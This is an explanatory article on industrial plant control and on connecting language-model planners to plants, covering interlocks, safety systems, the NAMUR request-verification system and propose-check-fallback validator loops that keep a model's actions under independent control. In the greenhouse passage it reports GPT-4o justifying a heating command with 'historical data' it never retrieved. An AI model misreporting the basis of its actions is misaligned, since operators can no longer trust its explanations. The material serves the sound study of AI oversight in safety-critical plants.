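# Language-model planners in industrial plants and the independent interlocks that bound them

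## How an industrial plant is controlled and protected

Refineries, chemical works and factories run largely under automatic control. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures and flows, industrial computers compare the measurements with target values, and valves and motors make corrections. Hazardous plants usually also have separate protective equipment, which shuts down part of the process when a measurement passes a dangerous limit. The main international standard for this equipment in process plants is IEC 61511, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose Part 1 is titled *Functional safety* (2016).

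Companies and researchers have begun to connect large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to the control equipment. The harm a mistaken model could do depends on the model, on whether the protective equipment works without it, and on whether the model can interfere with that equipment.

### The levels of a control system

Engineers often sort a plant's devices and computers by the Purdue model, which has levels from 0 for the machinery to 5 for head office. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, use the model in their joint guidance on AI in industrial systems and say it is still widely accepted.

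- Level 0 holds the field devices, which touch the process itself. A flow meter on a pipe is one.
- Level 1 holds the local controllers. The usual example is the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors, runs fixed logic and drives equipment in a repeating cycle.
- Level 2 is where operators supervise and adjust many controllers at once, through a distributed control system (DCS) within one plant or a SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition) over a wide area such as a pipeline.
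- Level 3 covers the whole site. A historian, the database that stores past measurements, sits here.
- Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, with machines such as the servers that handle orders.

Real plants are not divided so neatly into levels. A DCS, for instance, has its own controllers, so it covers level 1 as well as level 2. Still, measurements generally go up the levels and commands come down, and a command from a higher level normally reaches a valve only through a level 1 controller.

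### Loops, setpoints and the scan cycle

The basic unit of control is the loop. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute, divides it into a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The sensor measures a quantity such as the flow in a pipe. The controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, the value it has to maintain, and calculates a correction. The actuator, often a control valve, makes the correction. The sensor then measures the result, and the cycle repeats.

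Operators change setpoints from a screen, and other control loops can change them too. In nested loops, the output of one loop becomes the setpoint of the next. For example, a temperature controller might calculate how much fuel a furnace needs and send that figure to a fuel-flow controller as its setpoint. According to NIST, such loops run on cycles from milliseconds to minutes. An operator or loop that changes a setpoint largely determines the valve's position without moving the valve directly.

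A PLC works in a repeating scan cycle. *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (2026), a paper on the mathematical checking of PLC programs, describes the steps: the PLC reads all its inputs into memory, runs its program from start to finish, writes the results to the actuators, handles communications, and starts again. One cycle typically takes 1 to 100 milliseconds. The related paper *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) explains that the stored inputs stay fixed during each scan, so the program uses the same values throughout. A change that arrives just after the inputs are read is not picked up for almost a full cycle, and the response reaches the valve at the end of the next cycle. The worst delay is therefore about two cycles, or 200 milliseconds for a PLC with a 100-millisecond cycle.

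Engineers write many of these programs in ladder logic, a notation that looks like a diagram of electrical relays. The same rule can exist as a circuit of real relays or as a line of ladder logic in a PLC's memory, and the choice strongly affects what software can later do to the rule. Either way, the same inputs and stored values always produce the same outputs.

### A fired heater

A fired heater is a furnace in which burners heat liquid flowing through metal tubes. The liquid carries heat away to the rest of the plant and so keeps the tubes cool. If the flow stops while the burners stay lit, the tubes can overheat until they bulge and burst, spilling their contents into the fire. In a January 2025 podcast episode, Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, points out that a rupture causes a little equipment damage if the tubes hold water. But it could easily kill someone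 in a hydrocracker, a refinery unit whose tubes can hold hydrogen, hydrocarbons and toxic hydrogen sulfide at more than 1,000 psi (about 70 bar).

A heater at the Marathon Martinez renewable diesel plant in California failed in this way on November 19, 2023. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated, and its *Fired Heater Tube Rupture and Fire at Marathon Martinez Renewables Facility* (2025) gives two causes. A valve that should have been closed was open, so much of the liquid bypassed the heater. Two of the four lit burners also had plates over their air inlets, so fuel probably burned among the upper tubes. The tubes were designed for 1,120 °F (604 °C) and reached 1,710 °F (932 °C). The fire caused third-degree burns over more than 80 percent of one worker's body and about $350 million in damage.

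In normal operation, a control loop regulates the flow of liquid to the tubes. A meter measures the flow, a controller compares the reading with the setpoint, and a control valve opens or closes to correct any difference. The loop can handle small disturbances but not a failed pump, because then no liquid flows even with the valve fully open.

Many heaters have an action for that case called minimum fire, which the basic process control system (BPCS) carries out. The BPCS keeps the plant in normal operation and, by IEC's definition, performs no safety instrumented function. When the measured flow goes low, the BPCS turns the fuel valve down to a small opening. The flame stays lit but gives off too little heat to harm the tubes, and the heater idles until the flow comes back.

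A separate low-flow trip shuts the fuel off altogether. It belongs to the safety instrumented system (SIS), a set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. The trip is effective, but recovering from it is expensive. Operators have to purge the firebox of gas and follow a lighting sequence before relighting the burners, and by then the product may be off specification or a whole reactor or distillation column may need a restart. Some companies therefore put a time delay on the trip and let minimum fire act first. Marszal of Kenexis considers this workable because tubes usually survive a total loss of flow for many minutes, and sometimes for hours or days. At Martinez, the rupture came about an hour after the burners were relit, towards the short end of that range, although the afterburning makes it an imperfect test of low flow alone.

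### Alarms, interlocks and relief valves

People in the industry use "interlock" and "safety system" loosely, and the heater is a good place to pull the different things apart.

An alarm alerts an operator, who must then act to change the process. Alarms often come through the BPCS, so a BPCS failure can both upset the process and silence the alarm. At Martinez, the first high-temperature alarms came at about 11:30 p.m. By 12:20 a.m., a minute before the rupture, 9 of the 13 temperature indicators inside the heater were in alarm. Marathon's procedures called for troubleshooting in response to those alarms but did not require a shutdown. CSB found that staff kept adjusting flows and air, though they could have stopped the heater remotely at any point. The injured worker was standing beside the heater, closing burner valves by hand.

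An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks an action, or forces a safe one, when a stated condition holds, without waiting for an operator. Minimum fire is a control-system interlock, so it shares equipment with ordinary control. This is a weakness because, if a faulty flow sensor caused the low flow, the same sensor is unlikely to detect it. IEC 61511 limits how far a plant may rely on control-system interlocks.

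The low-flow trip, which closes the fuel valve when flow is low, is a safety instrumented function (SIF), meaning one protective action of the SIS. The IEC counts every device from the sensor to the final element, here the fuel valve, as part of the SIS. Martinez shows why the sensor belongs in that definition. The heater had a low-flow trip, but the open valve diverted the liquid at a point downstream of the trip's flow meter. The meter kept registering adequate flow while too little liquid reached the tubes, so the trip never acted.

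A hardwired interlock is a rule built from physical circuits. On the heater, a flow switch could keep energised a relay that holds the fuel valve open against a spring. When the flow drops, the switch opens, the relay loses power and the spring closes the valve. A single trip can be both hardwired and a SIF, because "hardwired" describes how the protection is built and "SIF" describes its role in the safety design.

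Finally, a plant has mechanical devices such as the relief valve, which needs neither electricity nor a signal. A spring holds it shut until the pressure is high enough to lift it. It protects only against excess pressure. The Martinez tube was designed for 975 psi but burst at roughly 620 psi because the hot metal had lost its strength. A relief valve set near the design pressure would have stayed closed.

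### What software can alter

| Protection | On the heater | What software can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | High tube temperature | The limit, the message, and whether it appears |
| Control-system interlock | Minimum fire | The whole rule |
| Programmable SIF | Low-flow trip run by a safety PLC | The rule, the trip limit and the input values, given engineering access |
| Hardwired interlock | Flow switch, relay and fuel valve | Nothing in the circuit |
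| Mechanical device | Relief valve | Nothing |

Programmable protections can run diagnostics on themselves and handle complicated logic, and an engineer can add something like the heater's trip delay without rewiring a cabinet. But the rule is stored in memory, where somebody with the right access can change it without going near the plant. *PLC-BinX* (2026), a paper on the analysis of PLC program code, notes that even small changes to PLC logic may directly alter the physical process. A protection can also be disabled without changing its program. IEC defines a bypass as any action or facility that prevents all or part of the SIS from doing its job, and one of its examples is an engineering tool that forces an input to a chosen value. There are still some physical obstacles to tampering, such as the key switch on PLCs and safety systems, which NIST advises plants to leave in the "Run" position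 except during programming.

A hardwired circuit has no memory to rewrite, so changing it takes a person at the equipment with tools. This is slow and inconvenient, which is partly intentional for a protection. The label "hardwired" still needs checking, because many modern sensors are "smart" transmitters that run their own programs. A relay that depends on one is exposed to anything software can change inside the transmitter.

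### Process safety time

A protection also has to be fast enough, which is judged against the process safety time. This is the time between a failure in the process or the BPCS that could lead to a hazardous event and the moment that event would happen if the SIF did not act. For the heater, it runs from the failure of the pump to the bursting of a tube. It depends only on the process, so a faster valve does not lengthen it. *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), from the consultancy Primatech, lists the term among the definitions IEC added to the standard in the 2016 edition.

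The SIF has only part of this time to act. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining trade magazine, divides it into the time the process takes to reach the trip point and the time left for the SIF. In another Kenexis episode, Marszal illustrates the first part with a reactor whose cooling pump fails. Coolant keeps moving for a while, the reactor warms slowly through its normal range, and the metal sleeve around the thermometer has to heat up before the thermometer registers anything. It can take minutes to reach the trip point, and the SIF cannot act until then.

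After the trip point the equipment needs time of its own. Marszal's usual allowance is ten seconds: one for the sensor, one for the logic and eight for the valve. Valves are the slow part. They close at about an inch of diameter per second, so a 30-inch valve needs 30 seconds. Then the process itself lags, since a firebox does not go cold the moment the fuel stops. All of this has to fit:

*time to reach the trip point + any deliberate delay + equipment response + process lag < process safety time*

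In an example with invented figures, a heater tube would burst 900 seconds after the pump fails. The flow falls below the trip point after 30 seconds, the trip has a 300-second delay, the equipment takes 10 seconds to respond, and leftover heat threatens the tubes for another 120. The total is 460 seconds, well under 900. Lengthening the delay to 800 seconds would raise the total to 960, and the tube would burst even though every device worked as designed.

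Engineers agree less on how much margin is enough. Some require a SIF to respond within half the process safety time. Marszal sees no need for a fixed fraction, as long as the response is faster than the time available after the trip point. The definition published by the equipment users' association EEMUA, in *Process Safety Time*, includes a note that the system should be fast enough under worst-case conditions. This is a reason for caution, because the 900 seconds in the example would itself be an estimate. Marszal, who sits on the IEC 61511 committee, said in January 2025 that the next edition would specify a "maximum equipment response time" instead, to stop designers from counting time they do not have. The set of standards that IEC (2026) put on sale in February 2026 still contained the 2016 text with its 2017 amendment.

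### Language models and planners

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text plausibly, one small piece at a time. Given plant data and written instructions, it can produce a diagnosis or a list of steps. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. An answer can also be fluent and plausible but false, an error known as hallucination. Reducing the randomness makes the answers more repeatable but does not make them correct, and the agencies advise that plants should almost certainly not use such models to make safety decisions. A planner is a language model that proposes or issues supervisory actions, such as new setpoints, mode changes or recovery steps after an upset. On the heater, it might propose a lower outlet temperature or a switch to the spare pump. The level 1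 loops would still move the valves, but they hold a bad setpoint as accurately as a good one. If a planner sets the flow too low for the burners, the flow controller will deliver that flow, and only the heater's other protections can keep the tubes from overheating.

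## Where a language model can be connected

If a planner proposes too little flow for the heater, the proposal does no harm in a report that an engineer reads the next morning and rejects, but it is dangerous if software writes it straight into the flow controller. The table lists five ways to connect a language model to a plant, from least to most authority for the model.

| Position | What the model reads | What it can change | What stands between it and the equipment | How an error reaches the process |
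|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading exported data | Copies of plant data | Nothing in the plant | A one-way link, and the people who read its reports | Someone acts on a false report |
| Advising operators | Recent readings, procedures, simulations | Nothing directly | The operator, who enters every change | The operator accepts bad advice |
| Writing setpoints or modes | Live readings and a list of variables | The listed values, within limits | Checks on each request, then the level 1 controllers | A wrong but permitted value takes effect |
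| Writing PLC code | Existing programs, signal lists, written requirements | The control rules, including interlocks | The engineer, the compiler and any tests | A faulty rule sits in the PLC until some event exposes it |
| Acting as the controller | Sensor readings | Heaters, valves and motors | Only the interlocks, the SIS and mechanical devices | At once, with each command |

The main official advice on how far to connect a language model is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA and ASD's ACSC published on December 3, 2025. They wrote it with the AI Security Center of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

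The guidance places language models mainly at levels 4 and 5, the business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant. It expects mostly predictive models at levels 0 to 3, which are smaller programs trained for one job, such as spotting unusual readings. The guidance advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

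This guidance is not law; NSA (2025) announced it as a set of recommendations that plant owners "should follow". Using a planner to read exported data and advise operators is well within these recommendations. The agencies want plants to restrict planners that write setpoints on their own, but do not rule them out.

### Reading data that the plant exports

CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer that the plant push data out. A computer inside the plant network collects selected measurements and sends them to a storage area outside, where the model reads them. The alternative, letting the AI system log in and fetch what it needs, creates a permanent way into the plant that an attacker who takes over the AI system can also use.

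The strictest form of this is a data diode, a link that carries data in one direction only. NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries, made the diode one half of its NAMUR Open Architecture, a design for adding new software to a plant without changing the core control system. Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026), in *An Edge-Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, point out that the term "data diode" is used for quite different constructions. Some developers build the diode from ordinary two-way equipment and OPC UA, a common standard for exchanging industrial data, but Zhao and colleagues see difficulties in strictly enforcing one-way flow in that version. The problem resembles the one with interlocks, because one-way flow then depends on the link's settings, whereas a link with no physical return channel stays one-way whatever the software does.

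An error can still reach the process through people. The guidance gives the example of a fictional company that uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and identifies the risk that staff replace equipment too early. A missed failure would be worse. If a model's output wrongly indicated that the heater's tubes were in good condition and the plant therefore postponed an inspection, a tube could burst even though the one-way link had worked perfectly.

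### Advising operators

An operator consults an advisory model closer to the moment of decision. The operator describes a problem or asks a question, the model answers from recent plant data, and the operator decides whether to change anything.

Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* describes a product from the software company AspenTech that runs what-if scenarios in a process simulation and shows the operator a ranked list of options, each traceable to the simulation run behind it. The stated reason is that a language model asked to explain a controller unaided would be "just making up something". This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the design is sensible because the operator can check where a recommendation came from. The operator still has to judge whether the simulation matches the plant that day.

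This arrangement is weak because its only barrier is a person, who may be tired, busy or used to the model being right. The joint guidance warns that people who rely heavily on AI can miss safety information that the AI missed, and can lose the skills to run equipment without it. At Martinez, staff spent most of an hour making adjustments instead of shutting the heater down. An assistant that kept suggesting plausible adjustments might prolong such a delay.

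### Writing setpoints and starting sequences

Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, let language models write values into a Siemens PLC. Each model had a list of four variables (a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields) and three functions to read a value, overwrite it, or adjust it by an amount or a percentage. The functions did the arithmetic, so the model only had to pick the right function and fill in the numbers.

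The researchers gave 50 typed commands to each of five models. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 carried out 96 to 98 percent of them correctly, and two models with downloadable weights carried out 90 percent correctly. Most of the errors were wrong signs, as when GPT-5 raised the motor speed by 10 after being told to reduce it by 10. Another model set the speed to 5 when told to "drop motorspeed 5", and a third applied an increase of 20 twice.

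A check on the permitted range could miss all of these errors, because the wrong value may be a normal one. If the heater's operator asked for 10 percent less fuel and got 10 percent more, the fuel flow might well stay within its limits. Hofmann and colleagues also counted it as a failure when one model asked for confirmation instead of acting. That scoring is reasonable in a test of convenience, but on a hazardous plant a request for confirmation is often desirable.

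The team then moved the method to a working spray-coating machine, where spoken commands changed settings such as the application speed and started sequences such as cleaning the nozzle. To start a sequence, the software writes the sequence's name into a single variable, and the PLC runs it if the name matches a programmed sequence. Mode changes in a process plant could work the same way. The planner could then start only sequences that an engineer had already programmed, though it could still choose the wrong one or start it at the wrong time.

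*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) describes a language model connected as a slow supervisor above a fast conventional controller. The model revises targets or limits every few seconds or minutes, and the controller runs at millisecond rates between revisions. If a call to the model fails, the last value stays in force. This is harmless in steady operation, but after an upset the old setpoint may be wrong.

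They treat a hallucination as a disturbance to the loop. Call the ideal setpoint θ\*, and suppose the model returns θ\* + δ, where δ is its error. If the controller's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the setpoint, then

*change in controller output ≤ L × |δ|*

If a hypothetical simple controller moves the fuel valve by 2 percent for each degree, a setpoint 5 degrees too high opens the valve at most 10 percent too far. If the loop also stays stable under disturbances of that size, the temperature settles within some distance of its ideal value. This distance grows with the model's error and the time between updates.

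The main question is how large δ can get. Du and Chan assume a known upper limit on the probability of an error beyond any given size, and they allow for "heavy tails", which means that very large errors may not be very rare. They call the result a design template, not a theorem, and name the lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem. Even a proof of stability would not establish safety, because a stable loop can hold a dangerous setpoint.

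A language model can also adjust a controller's gains instead of its setpoint. The gains determine how strongly the controller responds to a deviation, and badly chosen ones can make a loop oscillate around a correct setpoint. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) uses language models to choose the gains of PID controllers, the most common type in industry. A small model that runs on a single graphics processor often got the gains right on the first attempt. However, the paper states that its benchmark does not establish readiness for a plant, and it recommends an analytical check before any gains take effect.

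### The request path back into the plant

A data diode blocks incoming data by design, so a planner that writes setpoints needs another route into the control system. NAMUR's solution is "verification of request", set out in its recommendation NE 178. The outside program submits a request instead of addressing a controller directly, and a separate system approves or rejects the change. According to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*, the requester receives status messages about the request that reveal nothing about the plant's internal systems.

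Zhao and colleagues built such a system on a single industrial computer. It works in six steps, illustrated here with a small water tank. Pakala and Diedrich (2024) used the tank in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* to demonstrate a draft of the recommendation. A pump fills the tank through an inlet valve, and an outside program sends a request to close the valve.

1. **Authentication and authorisation.** The system checks who sent the request and whether that sender may ask for this kind of change.
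2. **Request verification.** It checks that the request is complete and its entries are valid.
3. **Mapping.** It translates "close the inlet" into a particular variable, here the switch of valve 0041. If no rule covers the request, the request fails.
4. **Propagation.** The request waits in a queue ordered by priority.
5. **Acceptance.** The system reads the current state of the plant and checks that the plant is ready. A rule might require certain staff to be present, for example.
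6. **Mapping verification.** It works out the final values and tests them against the plant's constraints. The tank's inlet may close only if the water is above the midpoint between its minimum and maximum levels, so that a reserve remains.

A request that fails at any step goes no further. If it involves several variables, either all of them change or none do. This is useful for a planner because carrying out only part of a recovery step can be worse than doing nothing. For example, if a planner proposes reducing the heater's fuel and liquid flow together, the flow should never be reduced alone.

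The checks are only as good as the rules behind them, which each plant has to write for itself. The six steps would catch GPT-5's reversed sign only if the result broke one of those rules. Authentication does little against this sort of error either, since it proves only that a request came from the planner. The joint guidance also recommends that plants log an AI system's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them from an operator's.

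According to Pakala and Diedrich, NE 178 calls for efforts to automate the acceptance step and avoid human interference. Zhao and colleagues likewise present automation as a way to save operators work and prevent their mistakes. The agencies, by contrast, want a person in the loop when AI takes active control. NE 178 covers all kinds of optimisation software, much of which always gives the same answer for the same data. A language model may give different answers, which is a good reason to keep a person at the acceptance step even where NE 178 recommends automating it.

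### How long a model takes to answer

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, timed three models on a simulated heating task. At each step the model chose one of five levels of heating or cooling. The averages include retries after rejected answers:

| Model | Average time per decision |
|---|---|
| Small model trained for the task and run locally | 3.84 seconds |
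| GPT-4o | 4.50 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.28 seconds |

A PLC finishes a scan in 1 to 100 milliseconds. The fastest of these models would take about 3.84 seconds to respond, as long as 38 to 3,840 scans, which is too slow for a loop that must correct a flow several times a second.

The model's delay in answering hardly matters for supervisory decisions. An operator may spend minutes choosing a new outlet temperature, and the heater then needs time to reach it. The model's answer is based on data that is a few seconds old, but the plant changes little in that time unless an upset is under way.

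On average, a language model would be fast enough for some slow protective actions. If DeepSeek-V3's average response time replaced the one second that Marszal allows for a safety function's logic, the equipment response would take a little over 15 seconds instead of ten, still well within the 900 seconds of the earlier heater example. A stronger reason than speed to keep a language model out of the low-flow trip is that its answer may be wrong. The worst-case response must also fit within the process safety time, and an average gives little indication of the worst case. Wang and colleagues note that models reached over the internet have variable delays, and if the connection fails, the answer may never arrive.

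### Writing PLC code

A model can affect an interlock without exchanging messages with the plant. For example, an engineer might describe a change to a coding assistant, copy the answer into the PLC's programming software, compile it and download it to the controller, which then runs the assistant's code on every scan. If the same program contains the minimum-fire interlock, the new version may have changed it.

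An error in control code rewritten by a language-model assistant can stay hidden for years, whereas a wrong setpoint usually shows on the operators' screens within minutes. If a rewritten fuel routine has lost its low-flow condition, the heater runs normally until a pump fails, and then the fuel valve stays open. The separate low-flow trip should still act, provided nobody has also used the assistant on the safety PLC.

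*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) divides an assistant's access into four levels: giving advice, writing code, compiling it and deploying it to the PLC. The engineer has to start each step and confirm the deployment. Kersting and Benndorf demonstrated the assistant on a machine that sorts coloured metal discs. The assistant had the machine's signal list and existing programs, but these did not include where the disc magazines stood or which way the belt ran, so the researchers had to explain both. In a chemical plant, the missing detail might be which side of a flow meter a bypass valve is on.

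Kersting and Benndorf cite Spec2Control, a system that turns written descriptions into control logic and reportedly reduces engineering effort by 94 to 96 percent. Several automation vendors already sell coding assistants, so writing control logic may be the easiest way for a language model to reach a plant where nobody decided to install one.

Successful compilation is weak evidence that the code works. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, had eight models write programs for 301 tasks and compared the outputs with those of reference programs after every scan. About 84 percent of the programs compiled, but only 72 percent behaved correctly. Some errors lasted just a few scans. In a set of 157 faulty programs, checking only the final outputs would have missed 98, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34. On real equipment, a brief wrong output can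 start a motor or release a latch.

In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected generated programs to simulated machinery and observed the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84 percent of the easy cases, which involve a single function, and in 24.5 percent of the hard ones, where independent jobs share equipment. A program can finish its task and still break a safety rule, for instance by operating without an interlock, so the researchers counted violations separately. GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 65 percent of the hard motion-control cases that ran.

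In one typical failure, a program signals a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and raises a lift. If the gripper is slow, the lift goes up without the workpiece. The commands are in the right order, but the program doesn't check that the first has worked before starting the second. A heater program with the same flaw might light the burners after a fixed purge time without checking that air had flowed.

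Another failure shows the limits of letting AI check its own work. An automated workflow wrote both a program and the properties used to verify it. Both required confirmation that a receiver had the workpiece before the gripper let go, but the machine could confirm this only after the release. The program passed its checks because they contained the same mistake, but it could never finish the task.

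These figures probably understate what a careful engineer could achieve with a current model, because in the main comparison each model wrote three separate programs for every task without tools, feedback or a chance to revise. However, Kim and colleagues also tried four workflows that added verification and found no consistent improvement. The tasks came from manufacturing, and the researchers have not validated the simulated machines against measurements from real ones.

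### Acting as the controller

Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, used GPT-4o to directly control a physical greenhouse, an acrylic box about half a metre wide with a live plant inside. At each step, the model received the target temperature and the temperatures inside and outside. It returned a power level for the 100-watt heater, an on or off command for the fan, and a short explanation. Some versions could also search a database of earlier runs or test actions in a predictive model first.

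All the versions followed the target temperature, including the one with no tools. The extra tools changed the style of control more than they improved its accuracy, and no version was best at both accuracy and economy. When the researchers changed the prompt to make low fan use the first priority, the versions with predictive models used the fan less, but they tracked the temperature worse when the target fell, because the fan was the main means of cooling. Being able to change the controller's behavior with one sentence of English is convenient, but it also means that an edit to a prompt needs the same care as an edit to a control program.

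In one case, GPT-4o's database query failed, and the model ordered 75 percent heat with the fan running, citing "historical data" it had never retrieved. The error was of no consequence in a box with a 100-watt heater. Rasheed and colleagues call the choice arbitrary and observe that a quick look at the log exposes the failure. But when a model acts as the controller, the command takes effect before anyone reads the log.

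Simulations have produced similar results. The small model that Wang and colleagues trained chose the same action as a set of expert rules in 91.5 percent of 15,000 steps. The rules ran alongside the model and supplied the action whenever it kept getting the answer wrong, so they could have chosen every action without it. Kernács and Hornyák (2025), in *LLM-Based Querying and Prognostic Evaluation in Industrial Control Systems*, found that a model could go beyond predefined rules in a simulated plant, but they list response time, safety assurance and interpretability as obstacles to safety-critical use. None of these experiments involved equipment like a fired heater.

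### The case for more authority, and against it

The argument for giving planners more authority starts from the limits of fixed rules. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) argues that conventional automation copes only with situations its designers foresaw, and that adapting it takes scarce, expensive expertise. The shortage matters most when equipment fails in a way that nobody on the night shift has seen before. A model given every manual and incident report might suggest something useful within seconds.

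*Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* proposes a system in which language-model agents monitor the process and respond to faults, including unexpected ones. The agents test their corrective actions in a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the plant.

A simulation contains only the behaviour that somebody modelled, so a fault that nobody listed may be missing from the twin as well. A harmful action may then pass the check. At Martinez, a simulation with the open valve modelled as closed would have shown plenty of liquid in the heater's tubes. The check is therefore least reliable for unlisted faults, which are the ones that make the planner attractive. Xia accepts part of this objection, acknowledging that the approach depends on precise digital models and still needs people in safety-critical conditions.

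Staff shortages are also a reason both for and against installing a planner. CISA and ASD's ACSC want AI-enabled processes to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation, but they expect reliance on AI to erode the skills that manual operation requires. A plant that installs a planner because it has too few experienced operators may end up with even fewer who could take over.

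Most control researchers cited here do not propose replacing the controller. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, describe language models as a way to extend what engineers can do. Du and Chan would keep the conventional controller and pass every output of the model through a safety filter. They observe that more capable systems frequently come with weaker formal assurances. The case for giving a model authority is strongest where a decision is slow and easy to reverse. On the heater, a planner might adjust the outlet temperature by a degree or two on its own, but it would need an operator's approval to switch to the spare pump and could not alter the low-flow trip.

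## Checking the model's proposals before they reach a controller

A planner that is allowed to adjust the heater's outlet temperature on its own will eventually propose a bad value. A validator is a program outside the language model that accepts or rejects each proposal before it reaches a controller. The request system of NE 178 is an example, and it takes no further action after refusing a bad request. Researchers working on language models usually also let the model try again, and add a fallback that takes over if it keeps failing.

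### The propose, check and fall back loop

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, set out a general form of this loop. They have in mind faults that the plant's fixed logic does not cover, where an operator would have to work out how to reach a safe operating mode without a shutdown. The ordinary controllers stay as they are, and the planner works above them:

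1. Software writes a prompt from the state of the plant, the detected fault and the relevant parts of a knowledge graph, a database of the plant's equipment, connections and rules.
2. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, such as a new setpoint.
3. The validator accepts or rejects the action.
4. After a rejection, the software adds the reason to the prompt and the model proposes again.
5. If the model uses up a fixed number of attempts, control passes to a fallback that engineers designed in advance.

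In slightly simplified notation, one pass through the loop is

*p = Φ(x, f, R(K, x, f), h)*

*a ~ π(p), with a in A*

*z = V(x, a, K, M)*

The first line defines the prompt p, where x is the plant state, f is the fault, K is the knowledge graph and h is the list of rejections so far. R selects the relevant part of K, and Φ assembles the prompt from these inputs. In the second line, the model π produces an action a from the set A of actions available to the planner. The "~" means that the same prompt can lead to different actions. In the third line, the validator V gives a verdict z using M, which is either a table of permitted changes or a digital twin. The software carries out the action only if z is "accept".

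The following example of the loop uses invented figures. The fired heater's main pump is wearing out and delivers only 70 percent of normal flow, still above the low-flow trip point. The unit downstream is short of heat. The planner has four attempts.

| Attempt | Proposal | Verdict | Reason returned to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start spare pump P-103 | Rejected | The plant has no P-103; the spare is P-102 |
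| 2 | Start spare pump P-102 | Rejected | P-102 is out for maintenance |
| 3 | Raise the outlet temperature by 10 °C to make up for the lost flow | Rejected | In simulation, the tubes pass their limit by 8 °C after 14 minutes |
| 4 | Lower the outlet temperature by 10 °C | Accepted | None; the tubes stay 12 °C below their limit |

The software now writes the lower setpoint, and the temperature controller turns down the fuel as it would for an operator. The downstream unit gets even less heat, which reduces production but does not endanger the tubes. If the fourth proposal had also failed, the fallback might have put the heater on minimum fire. The low-flow trip stays active throughout, so if the pump had failed completely during the third attempt, the trip would have shut off the fuel after its usual delay, whatever the loop was doing.

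The reasons in the last column matter because they are the only feedback the model gets. Vyas and colleagues recommend that a rejection name the limit, the size of the violation and the actuator involved, since "rejected" alone doesn't indicate what to change. They also recommend stopping the loop when the same type of failure keeps recurring, not only after a set number of attempts. In the heater example, the four proposals fail or succeed for different reasons, which looks like progress, but a model that invented a pump name four times would probably never produce an acceptable proposal.

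They also want the plant to log every proposal with its context, verdict and outcome, and they call this record non-negotiable for industrial use. Because a cloud provider may change a model without notice, they advise plants to stay on a fixed model version and, after any update, to replay a set of recorded faults and check whether the validator still accepts the model's answers.

### Symbolic checks and simulation checks

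The validator rejected the first two heater proposals through what Vyas and colleagues call symbolic validation, which compares a proposal with a description of the plant's equipment and permitted operating states. It rejected the third through what they call simulation-based validation, which copies the plant's current state into a digital twin, applies the proposal there and calculates how the process would develop.

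| | Symbolic check | Simulation check |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Does the pump exist, and may it start now? | Will the tubes stay below their limit? |
| What it catches | Invented equipment, forbidden changes of state, the wrong valves for the chosen mode | Targets the plant cannot reach, valves already fully open, recovery that takes too long |
| What it misses | How the process behaves over time, and anything the records have wrong | Faults that the twin does not include, and harm after the simulated period ends |
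| Cost per attempt | Almost nothing, so many retries are affordable | Most of the time the attempt takes, so only a few retries are affordable |
| Cost to set up | Collecting and correcting the plant's records | Building a twin and keeping it true to the plant |

The two practice plants that Vyas and colleagues published as software show when each check is enough. One is a mixing unit with three batch tanks that empty into a fourth. If the main pump fails or its line clogs, the planner has to switch to the bypass pump. If only a sensor fails, the main route still works and switching is unnecessary. A table of faults and permitted routes is enough to check the planner's choice in all of these cases.

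The other is a stirred-tank reactor in which a chemical reaction gives off heat. As deposits build up on the cooling surfaces, the cooling valve opens further until it is fully open. A planner might then propose a lower temperature. A symbolic check would accept this temperature because it is within the permitted range, but the reactor cannot reach it. A simulation would show this, and the planner would have to reduce the incoming flow instead.

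Many real faults need both checks, because the plant must first change mode and then move to new setpoints for that mode. The software must track which stage it is in, or the model may treat a bad setpoint as evidence that the mode was wrong. For slow actions such as a long temperature ramp, Vyas and colleagues also compare the measured temperatures with the predicted ones after the command is sent.

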